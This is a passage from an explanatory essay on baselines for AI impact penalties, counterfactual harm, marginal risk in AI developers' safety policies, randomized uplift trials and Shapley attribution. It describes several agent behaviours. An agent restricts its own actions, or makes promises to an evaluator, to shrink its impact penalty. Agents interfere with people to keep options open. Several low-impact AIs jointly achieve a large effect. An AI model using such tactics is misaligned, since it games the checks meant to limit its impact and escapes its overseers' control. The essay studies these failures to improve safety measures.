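In a variant of this example, the robot can make itself unable to move south for the next $n$ turns, where $n > 30$, before setting off and without using a turn. The red button is south of the direct route, so the robot would have to wait out the restriction before it could reach the button. Restricting itself incurs a single penalty of $p(\gamma^7-\gamma^{n+3})$. The robot can then take the direct route without further penalty, because moving no longer changes how soon it could reach the red button.

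Armstrong leaves the values open. With $\gamma = 0.8$, $r = 500$, $p = 100$ and a restriction of 31 turns, the results are:

| | Discounted reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | 83.9 | 60.5 | 23.4 |
| Detour | 0.0 | 41.7 | −41.7 |
| Restriction, then direct route | 83.9 | 20.9 | 63.0 |

The robot would give up as much as 39.5 to be unable to move south. Yet it never had any reason to go south, since it gets nothing for reaching the red button. The restriction changes only what the robot could have done, and the penalty depends on that.

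The long restriction doesn't always incur a smaller penalty than the direct route. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalties would be 22.2 and 7.6 respectively. But the argument still holds with a shorter restriction, because 12 turns are enough to get the robot past the red button and on to the blue one, and the penalty is smaller than the direct route's at every discount factor below 1.

The starting-state and inaction baselines have the same problem. In both, the robot used for comparison stays 7 squares from the red button, so the penalty at a distance of $n$ squares is $p|\gamma^7-\gamma^n|$. The real robot would again benefit from making sure it could never reach the red button in fewer than 7 turns.

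A follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, attributes the inconsistency to the deviation measure. Attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, so the agent can change its penalty by changing which actions are available. If the penalty depended only on the states, it would be an ordinary reward function and the agent would have no incentive to do this. This holds even for stepwise inaction, so resetting the baseline at each step is not the cause.

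The post then concedes that this only partly avoids the problem. We could keep "move south" in the list of actions but describe a state in which it has no effect. The agent would then count as time-consistent, because its list of actions never changes, but it would still put itself in that state and behave as before.

In the comments, one reader questioned whether an agent could have an action missing from the model of its environment, such as breaking its own legs. That would be a separate error in the model. The reader also thought it matters who calculates the penalty. An outside evaluator could calculate it as if the agent had never restricted itself, making the restriction useless. But if the evaluator accepted the agent's word about which actions it had ruled out, the agent could promise never to take any high-penalty action, and the evaluator would drop those actions from the calculation.

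### A baseline policy in place of inaction

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, replace inaction with a more general *baseline policy*, which represents whatever happens by default. It could be doing nothing, but it doesn't have to be. They also replace the penalty with an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks later. Each possible later task is to reach some goal state. If the agent could reach goal $i$ in $n_i$ steps, the basic version of the reward is proportional to

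$$\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{n_i},$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability that goal $i$ will be the next task.

This gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. Suppose a person is about to eat some food on a table. Before they eat it, the agent could reach both a state with food and a state without it. Afterward, it can reach only the state without food. If each state is equally likely to be the goal and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the sum is 0.995 before the person eats and 0.5 afterward. The agent would therefore keep the food from the person unless the goal without food were at least 100 times as likely as the goal with it.

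The paper turns this into a definition. Take away the reward for the current task, and let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the total extra reward that policy $\pi$ would earn from the starting state. If $\pi'$ is the baseline policy, there is an *interference incentive* whenever some policy $\pi$ has

$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

An agent with no task should have no reason to depart from the default. If it can earn more reward by departing, that extra reward is causing the interference.

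To remove the incentive, the paper adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. The real agent gets credit for a goal only when both agents could have reached it. If the reference agent needs $n'_i$ steps, the term for each goal becomes $\gamma^{\max(n_i,n'_i)}$. The reference agent let the person eat, so the goal with food now adds nothing to the score. Keeping the food on the table scores 0.495, and letting the person eat it scores 0.5. This method removes the incentive in any environment without chance events, because the new term can never exceed $\gamma^{n'_i}$, the value the agent would get by following the baseline policy.

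In the experiments, an agent without a baseline policy took the sushi in every episode, and an agent with one never did. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the first agent took the sushi an average of 0.64 times per episode and the second 0.05 times. The neural-network version also reduced side effects in a larger puzzle with three movable boxes, from 3 per episode to about 1. The agents didn't need a perfect model of inaction because they estimated its effects from times they had tried doing nothing.

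Because of the open door, the paper runs the baseline policy from the start of the episode, so it relies on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. It leaves the choice of policy to future work, saying only that the policy should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent isn't responsible for outcomes it doesn't cause. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* says instead that a baseline should represent a safe policy. The difference matters for the agent that took over a moving car. If it had then done nothing, the car would have crashed, and it is hard to deny that the agent would have caused the crash.

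Chance events cause another problem. In the paper's example, a person walks into a room and has a 10 percent chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't interfere if the person is going to knock over the vase, and it shouldn't break the vase otherwise. But suppose chance plays out independently in the reference agent's world. If the real agent does nothing, the vase survives in both worlds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it guards the vase, the probability rises to 0.9, so the agent has an incentive to interfere.

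The incentive disappears if chance events turn out the same way in both worlds. Whenever the person knocks over the vase in the reference agent's world, guarding the real vase earns nothing, and the probability is 0.9 either way. A simulation can achieve this by using the same random numbers for both worlds. The paper says it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation, because someone would have to know whether the person would have knocked over the vase if the agent had done nothing.

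## Harm and risk measured against what would have happened anyway

An impact penalty compares states of the world, whether or not anyone is better off in them. Harm is narrower, because an action harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would be in some other situation. To choose that situation, we again have to ask what would have happened anyway.

The usual answer in philosophy is the *counterfactual comparative account*, which Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm. It has three premises:

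1. Each course of events leaves a person at some level of well-being, all things considered.
2. For each action, there is a course of events that would have followed if the agent had not performed it.
3. The action harms the person if, and only if, they would have been better off in that other course of events. It benefits them if they would have been worse off.

The phrase "had not performed it" causes a problem. Suppose Alice thinks about giving Bob her golf clubs and decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so by the third premise Alice has harmed him, but most people would say she has only failed to do him a favor.

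Richens and colleagues therefore compare each action with a *default action*, which the person asking about harm must choose. If the default is that Alice keeps her own clubs, keeping them harms nobody. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand the clubs over, and keeping them does harm him. Richens and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default. They compare this choice to choosing the control treatment in a medical trial, which the definition of a treatment effect also leaves to the researcher.

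### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Let $a$ be the action, $\bar a$ the default action, $y$ the outcome and $U$ the person's utility. If $y^*$ is an outcome that might have followed the default action, the harm is

$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(y^*)-U(y)\}.$$

The formula averages over the possible values of $y^*$, given what actually happened. It counts only the cases where the person would have been better off under the default. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the change in expected utility compared with the default.

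Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover by themselves. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. If the default is no treatment, the results for 100 patients are:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
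| Die, but would have survived untreated (harm) | 0 | 10 |
| Benefit minus harm | 30 | 30 |

Survival rates alone give no reason to prefer either treatment. Richens and colleagues say that doctors favor treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

The figure of 10 assumes that treatment 2 is just as likely to kill patients who would have recovered as patients who would have died. With the same survival rates, the harm would be 0 if it killed only patients who were going to die anyway, and 20 if it killed only patients who were going to recover.

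This makes it hard to tell from outside how much harm an AI expects to do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who sees an AI's decisions and their results. They assume that the AI correctly predicts how often each outcome follows each decision. Even so, the observer can't see what the AI believes about which patients would have recovered untreated. If the survival rate is $p$ under the AI's decision and $p_0$ under a baseline decision, the observer can conclude only that

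$$\max(0,\;p_0-p)\;\leq\;\text{expected harm}\;\leq\;\min(p_0,\;1-p).$$

For both treatments, $p_0$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.8, so the expected harm could be anything from 0 to 0.2. An AI that prescribes treatment 2 might believe that, of every 100 patients it treats, it kills 20 who would otherwise have lived, or that it kills none.

These limits follow from the definition of harm in Bellot and colleagues' proof, but their published theorem gives different ones. Here its limits would be 0.3 and 0.5, which can't be right because the proportion of patients who die is only 0.2. The theorem's limits actually apply to the chance that a patient would survive under both decisions.

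### An agent that avoids doing harm

Richens and colleagues propose that an AI should maximize $U-\lambda h$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight on harm, $h$. This objective has the same form as an impact penalty with a truncated measure, since $h$ ignores gains, but $h$ measures losses in the person's own utility. With any positive $\lambda$, treatment 1 scores higher than treatment 2.

Harm aversion can also lead to more deaths. Suppose treatment 2 cured 90 percent of patients and killed 10 percent. Of 100 patients, it would save 15 more than treatment 1 and kill 5 who would have recovered without it, so 90 would survive instead of 80. An agent with $\lambda$ above 2 would still choose treatment 1. Whether that choice is right depends on whether a death the doctor causes is worse than one the doctor fails to prevent, and whoever sets $\lambda$ has to decide that.

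Reducing harm sometimes means giving up little benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their measure to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, using no treatment as the default for comparison. By lowering the dose slightly, a doctor could avoid 90 percent of the expected harm and lose only 2 percent of the average improvement in symptoms.

Risk aversion differs from harm aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has put $80 into an investment with an uncertain return. Her AI assistant could scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. A risk-averse assistant never makes the trade. It shrinks or cancels the investment instead, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone, so it never lowers her expected return.

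Richens and colleagues also prove that designers can't fix this by adjusting a reward that depends only on actions and outcomes. Under mild conditions, for any such reward, some change in the environment would make the highest-scoring action needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains.

### A default level of well-being

Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction to the medicine. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor has done exactly that, and the measured harm is zero. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use this case to argue for a default level of utility, $d$, in place of a default action. By their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

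- The person's utility is below $d$.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is *strict* if the alternative would, in fact, have left the person no worse off.

The default $d$ can depend on local expectations. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by ending their life may disagree only about $d$. Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage and give no general method for setting the default.

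Richens and colleagues address the allergy case by changing the default action to giving no medicine. That is the comparison people want when they ask whether the medicine harmed the patient, regardless of what the guidelines told the doctor to do.

The two definitions can disagree about the treatments above. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), takes being cured as the default level, so the probability of harm is the probability of causing death. It also compares each action with every alternative, not just with no treatment. Suppose the two treatments work independently of each other. Under each treatment, 20 patients in 100 die, and the other treatment would have cured 16 of those 20. Each treatment therefore harms 16 patients in 100 by this definition, which misses the difference that Richens and colleagues wanted to capture.

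### When someone else would have done it

The best-known objection to the counterfactual comparative account concerns backup causes. In one example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if Alice hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so the account implies that Alice did him no harm. In a military version by Beckers and colleagues, a drone mistakes a refugee camp for a rebel camp and bombs it, but the rebels were about to kill all the refugees anyway.

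Some philosophers respond by dropping the comparison. Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, calls harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it with better-behaved ideas. Elizabeth Harman defines harming as causing someone pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death, whatever would have happened otherwise. Richens and colleagues object that a person can be harmed without ending up in a bad state, as when a thief takes half of someone's lottery winnings and the victim is still rich. Matthew Hanser treats harm as the loss of some basic good. By that definition Bob has clearly been harmed, but Richens and colleagues point out that we can't tell from it who caused the harm.

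Beckers and colleagues keep the comparison but change the test for causation. Their test lets us hold some actual facts fixed while we imagine that the action did not happen. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. The cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

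Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by ignoring certain causal paths. Alice's theft affected Bob directly, and it also stopped Eve from robbing him. To find the *direct harm*, we ignore the effect on Eve and imagine that neither of them robbed Bob. He would then have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him. The *total harm* includes the effect on Eve and is zero.

Both replies work for a simple theft, but holding facts fixed can produce odd results. Richens and colleagues imagine a soldier drowning in a river, with two enemy sharpshooters watching. The first will shoot the soldier if his officer tries to rescue him, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, so the second sharpshooter kills the soldier and the first never fires. If we hold fixed that the first didn't fire and imagine a rescue, the soldier lives, so the officer counts as having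 harmed him, even though nothing the officer could have done would have saved him.

Ignoring causal paths raises the question of which paths to ignore. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2 from him. In a second case, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob to give him a painless death. The causal structure is the same in both cases, since Alice does something bad to Bob that prevents something worse. But many people would say that she harmed him only in the first. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice fired only to prevent the torture. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives whoever builds the model too much freedom to get the answer they want. Under Beckers and colleagues' own definition, both acts are harms but not strict harms.

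They apply strict harm to a self-driving car that detects a stationary car 8 seconds ahead. Its designers allow 10 seconds for a driver to respond to an alert, so the car swerves into the safety fence without alerting the driver, Bob, and injures him. If it had done nothing, Bob's injuries would have been much worse. The manufacturer can therefore say the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says he could have steered around the obstacle if alerted. If he is right, alerting him was an alternative with a better result, and the harm was strict. Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which alternatives to count, which a formula for harm can't settle.

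### Marginal risk

AI developers can be in Alice's position. If a company withholds a dangerous model and a rival releases an equally dangerous one a month later, the company has prevented very little harm. *Marginal risk* is the risk a system adds to that posed by existing tools and systems. It is measured against a world that contains everything except the new system.

This way of measuring risk became prominent in the debate over open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Developers can't take the weights back after publishing them, so critics asked how much damage an open model could help someone do. Supporters of open release replied that search engines, textbooks and closed models already offered much of the same help, and that only the extra help should count against a release.

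Developers of closed models now make similar comparisons in their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. When OpenAI announced the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI would do so only if overall risk did not increase. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. That August, it applied the framework to its Astra model and concluded in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

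Anthropic had previously promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, instead separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of other companies from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It commits to some stronger safeguards only if it is confident that the other relevant developers are following the recommendations too, whereas OpenAI's clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in response to a rival's carelessness.

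Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused to improve its safeguards and the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

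GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, accepts part of this argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than maintaining promises that a company won't follow in practice, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### A baseline that rises with each release

The case against judging releases by marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1 percent, and developers may release any model that adds no more than 0.5 percentage points. If each new model adds 0.4 points, every release is allowed, and after ten releases the chance is 5 percent. If developers had to compare every model with the original 1 percent, the second release would exceed the limit.

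OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not increase would help only if risk is compared with the world before the rival's release, because a baseline set after the release already includes the risk the rival added.

If two developers release equally capable models in the same week, each can say that its own model added nothing because the other was available anyway. Together the models may have added a great deal, and how much of that we assign to each depends on the order in which we count them. An AI company may also release a model early because a competitor has just released one. When that happens, a competitor that treats its rivals' releases as inevitable leaves out part of its own effect.

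A moving baseline can lead to a bad result even if every step looks like an improvement. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct an example with three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis, where each new treatment is compared with the current standard of care.

| | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1/6) | Latent tuberculosis (5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensive drug resistance (1/2) | Cure with side effects (1/2) |
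| Weak antibiotics | Some drug resistance (5/6) | Cure without side effects (1/6) |

The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensive resistance, some resistance, latent disease, cure with side effects and cure without them. At least half of all patients would do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, so doctors adopt strong antibiotics. At least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so doctors switch again. Each change harms no more patients than it helps, but at least two thirds of patients end up worse off on weak antibiotics than they would have been with no treatment.

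Part of the problem is that counting people ignores how much better or worse off each of them is. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utility, which can't rank options in a circle. If we score the outcomes from 1 to 6, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5. But this method can't distinguish Richens and colleagues' two treatments, because they have the same expected utility. Another way to avoid the circle is to give every option one harm score against a single default, such as no treatment.

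Anthropic's policy contains a fixed baseline of this kind. One of its thresholds concerns models that could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. According to a footnote, "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That comparison stays the same however many models companies release. Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would consider this threshold crossed if progress reached twice the fastest sustained rate the company had seen without significant help from AI, and AI was plausibly a large part of the reason.

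A fixed baseline shows how dangerous a capability is, but not how much a company would reduce risk by withholding one model. If six similar models are already available, a seventh may be far more dangerous than anything from 2023, yet withholding it would change little. A developer could publish both the risk measured against a fixed baseline and the risk the model adds to what is already available. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads Anthropic's new Risk Reports as an attempt to be candid about models that pose a large absolute risk but add little to the risk from rivals' models.

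### The control group as a baseline

A randomized trial lets researchers observe a version of what would have happened without a model, rather than rely on a developer's argument about it. They randomly assign people to a group with AI or a control group without it, and use the control group as the baseline. The trial estimates the average effect, but not what would have happened to each individual.

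*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions or human help. The researchers gave 77 of them internet access and the leading language models of the time, with some of the usual safety filters turned off. The other 76 had internet access with language models blocked.

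Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with five people in the control group (6.6 percent), which was not a significant difference. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group. They also got further on average in the tasks they didn't finish. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

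The result depends on what counts as success. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also compared beginners who had AI with beginners who had only the internet, but on biology problems they could solve at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Answering questions about laboratory work is evidently easier than doing the work. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

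Another problem with Hong and colleagues' baseline is that four people in the control group, which was meant to have no AI, said they had occasionally used it to help them study. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. A control group without any language models also can't be used to measure the marginal risk of a new release, because by 2025 anyone could use several such models. To measure what one more would add, researchers would have to give the control group the models that were already available. Anthropic's fixed baseline would instead require giving it the models of 2023.

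A control group without AI has become harder to find in software development. METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers. They listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Fortune reported that the developers expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down. METR began a larger trial that August, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives these results:

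| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and thinks AI probably saved more time than they suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off.

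Suppose AI saves 60 percent of the time on a third of a developer's tasks and nothing on the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, the average saving is 20 percent. But if the developer keeps half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, only a fifth of the remaining tasks benefit, and the trial measures a saving of 12 percent instead of 20.

Even for the tasks that developers submitted, the two conditions became harder to compare. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while waiting for one to finish, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Others said they now attempted different kinds of tasks because they had AI, or that the quality of the finished work differed, and time per task doesn't measure either change.

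METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and a return to giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI on every task or on none. This would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects that even more of them would refuse to join.

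## How the order of changes alters the effect assigned to each

A trial that compares developers who have AI tools with developers who don't gives one figure for all the tools together. To say how much each tool contributed, we have to count them one at a time. The order in which we count them can change the total or, if the total is fixed, each tool's share of it. That order need not match the order in which the changes happened, and several may have happened at once.

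### A total that depends on the order

Take the household that gains from plan A, the AI service that halves the price of good 1. Suppose a second service, plan B, cuts the price of good 2 from 1 to 0.25. An economist who adds up the ordinary consumer surplus gets one of these totals (rounding makes the rows slightly uneven):

| | Plan A | Plan B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A counted first | 44.7 | 55.5 | 100.1 |
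| Plan B counted first | 44.7 | 41.6 | 86.2 |

Plan A is worth 44.7 in either order, because the household buys $20 + 50/p_1$ units of good 1 whatever good 2 costs. Plan B is worth more after plan A, because the 40 necessary units of good 1 are then cheaper and the household has more to spend on good 2. It buys $40/p_2$ units of good 2 after plan A, compared with $30/p_2$ without plan A, so it gains more from a low price of good 2.

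Bhattacharya (2016), in *Empirical Welfare Analysis for Discrete Choice*, writes the surplus from several price changes as an integral along a path $L$ from the old prices to the new ones. For two goods it is

$$\Delta CS = -\int_L \left(x_1\,dp_1 + x_2\,dp_2\right).$$

An integral of this kind gives the same answer along every path only if

$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial p_2} = \frac{\partial x_2}{\partial p_1},$$

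a condition that Batley and Ibáñez (2013), in *On the Path Independence Conditions for Discrete-Continuous Demand*, state alongside a similar one for changes in income. Each good's price must have the same effect on purchases of the other good. For our household the left side is 0 and the right side is $-20/p_2$. The difference between the two totals comes from adding up this mismatch over all the prices between the old and the new:

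$$\int_{0.5}^{1}\int_{0.25}^{1}\frac{20}{p_2}\,dp_2\,dp_1 = 10\ln 4 = 13.9.$$

The same 13.9 appears if both services start and then both close, with plan A first each time. Every price returns to its starting level and the household is exactly as well off as before, yet the changes in its surplus add up to a gain of 13.9.

For some households, the order of the price changes does not affect the total. Dumagan and Mount (1991) state in *Measuring Hicksian Welfare Changes From Marshallian Demand Functions* that the surplus is unique if and only if the goods whose prices change have equal income elasticities. Our household starts with elasticities of 0.71 for good 1 and 1.67 for good 2. If it had no necessary units to buy and its utility were $x_1x_2$, both elasticities would be 1 and the total would be 104.0 in either order.

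Hicks's measures don't need this condition. They use compensated demand, the quantities in the cheapest basket that keeps the household at a fixed level of well-being. The two cross-price effects on compensated demand are always equal, because both are the same second derivative of the expenditure function. At the starting prices and a utility of 900, a small rise in either price increases compensated demand for the other good at a rate of 15 units per unit of price. Dumagan and Mount use this symmetry to show that the equivalent variation (EV) doesn't depend on the order. For plans A and B together, the EV is 166.3 and the compensating variation (CV) is 58.8, whichever plan comes first.

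Bhattacharya proves the corresponding result for choices between distinct options, such as schools or ways of commuting. When several prices change, the CV and EV are uniquely defined, but the average consumer surplus depends on the path the prices take. A single government policy may change several prices. In Bhattacharya's example, a tuition subsidy in an area with child labor is likely to raise children's wages too.

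The joint CV is the same in either order only if the economist keeps the original level of well-being as the baseline throughout. If the economist resets the baseline after plan A, the household, now better off, would pay 40.0 for plan B, which makes a total of 37.6 + 40.0 = 77.6. Doing the same with plan B first gives 30.0 + 37.6 = 67.6. The household would pay only 58.8 for both plans together. To get that figure with plan A first, the economist has to deduct the 37.6 for plan A from the household's income before pricing plan B. Resetting the baseline is also one reason why an AI agent's stepwise penalties need not add up to its total effect.

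Economists have to estimate demand from data, and Just and Gilligan (1998) warn in *Compensating Variation Without Apology* that the estimates may not fit any consistent set of preferences. The symmetry then fails, and measures of willingness to pay also become path-dependent.

### A fixed total with changing shares

The joint CV of 58.8 is the same in either order, but the plans' shares of it are not:

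| | Plan A | Plan B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A counted first | 37.6 | 21.2 | 58.8 |
| Plan B counted first | 28.8 | 30.0 | 58.8 |
| Average | 33.2 | 25.6 | 58.8 |

Each plan is worth less when the other is already in place. Before plan A, the household needs 30 units of good 2 to reach its original well-being at the lowest cost. After plan A it needs only 21.2, because it buys more of good 1, which is now cheaper, so it would pay less for a cut in the price of good 2. Alone, the plans would be worth 37.6 and 30.0, which add up to 8.8 more than the plans are worth together. Whichever plan we count second is therefore assigned 8.8 less than it would be worth alone. Averaging the two orders assigns each plan 4.4 less than it would be worth alone.

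This average is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. Let $v(S)$ be the effect when only the changes in the group $S$ take place. With $n$ changes in all, the share of change $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is what change $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

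The usual argument for this formula is that no other meets four requirements, or *axioms*:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total effect.
- **Symmetry:** two changes that always add the same amount get the same share.
- **Null player:** a change that never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if we add two effects together, each change's share of the sum is the sum of its shares of the two effects.

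H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that *contribution monotonicity* can replace the null player and additivity axioms. Under this axiom, a change's share depends only on what it adds to each group and never falls when those additions rise.

The effects assigned under any single order add up to the total effect, so the efficiency axiom alone does not require averaging over orders. The averaging comes from the symmetry axiom, which rules out favoring a change merely because of its place in the order. This requirement is reasonable for two independent price cuts. But if plan B could run only on computers that plan A had installed, plan B could not come first, and it is less clear why that order should count for half of the average.

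A fair share of the total may also be the wrong figure to base a decision on. Suppose plan B costs 25 and plan A already exists. Adding plan B is then worth only 21.2 to the household, which is less than its cost, even though its Shapley share of 25.6 makes it appear worth having. The share could still be useful for dividing a bill between the two services once someone has decided to run both.

### Three developers and one risk

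Suppose three AI developers each release a model that is enough to create a risk of 10, and a second or third such model adds nothing. The risk we assign to each developer depends on which others we include in the comparison:

| | Each developer | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Counted last, with both others present | 0 | 0 |
| Counted first, with neither present | 10 | 30 |
| Shapley share | 3.3 | 10 |

Suppose three developers each release a model, and any one of the models would create the same risk of 10 as all three together. A developer that reports marginal risk counts its own model last, after the other two, so all three can accurately report 0 while the world faces a risk of 10. If we count the models in order of release, the figures always add up to 10, but the first developer is assigned all of it. A company that expects a rival to release soon can then reduce its own figure to 0 by waiting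 until the rival has released.

The Shapley shares of 3.3 each add up to the total, but they don't predict how much the risk would fall if a developer withheld its model. The risk would fall by 10 if all three developers withheld their models, but it wouldn't fall at all if only one did.

The axioms also don't determine what counts as one cause, so the shares can change with how we divide a developer, even if the total risk stays at 10. Suppose one of the three developers splits into two companies, and each releases a model that could create the whole risk. There are now four equal shares of 2.5. The two new companies together get 5, up from 3.3, and the share of each other developer falls from 3.3 to 2.5. If instead one new company trains the model and the other hosts it, so that the model creates a risk only if both take part, their combined share is only 1.7, and each of the other developers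 gets 4.2.

### Harmless alone, harmful together

Some effects need several agents. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and two AIs that each work out one of the two coordinates for aiming a laser at it. Each AI is penalized only for its impact in worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so supplying a correct coordinate has almost no impact, but when both AIs are on, the laser deflects the asteroid.

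If deflecting the asteroid counts as an effect of 10, each AI contributes 0 when counted first and 10 when counted last, so its Shapley share is 5. Armstrong and Levinstein devised the example as a way to get a large benefit from low-impact AIs. But they warn that a series of AIs could do something large through their separate decisions, even if none has a large impact by itself. They suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but call this a patch rather than a general solution.

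Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, deal with harmful cases. In one, several warehouse robots carry large shelves through a narrow corridor at the same time and block it for people, which no robot would do alone. A central monitor calculates a joint penalty $R$ and divides it among the robots, so that each can plan by itself. Leaving out a tiny constant, robot $i$ gets

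$$B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R, \qquad b_i = \tfrac12\left(R^* + R - R_i^{\min}\right),$$

where $R_i^{\min}$ is the lowest joint penalty the robot could have achieved by changing only what it controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries, and $R^*$ is the highest possible penalty.

Dividing by $\sum_j b_j$ makes the shares add up to $R$ without averaging over orders. However, the rule breaks the null player axiom. Suppose $R$ and $R^*$ are both 10, one robot could have cut the penalty to 0, and a second couldn't have changed it at all. The rule assigns 6.7 to the first robot and 3.3 to the second.

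Rustagi and Saisubramanian chose their rule partly for speed. The Shapley value requires calculating the effect of every possible group of robots, and ten robots form 1,024 groups. In a test with two real robots, their method reduced the share of harmful states the robots entered from 40.3 to 10.3 percent. A standard alternative, which judges each robot's contribution while keeping the others fixed, reduced it only to 38.9 percent. Their method had also learned to predict penalties in new situations, so the blame rule may not explain all of this difference. Without that addition, their rule still beat the alternatives in simulations, but they didn't test the Shapley value.

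### What the absent agents would have done

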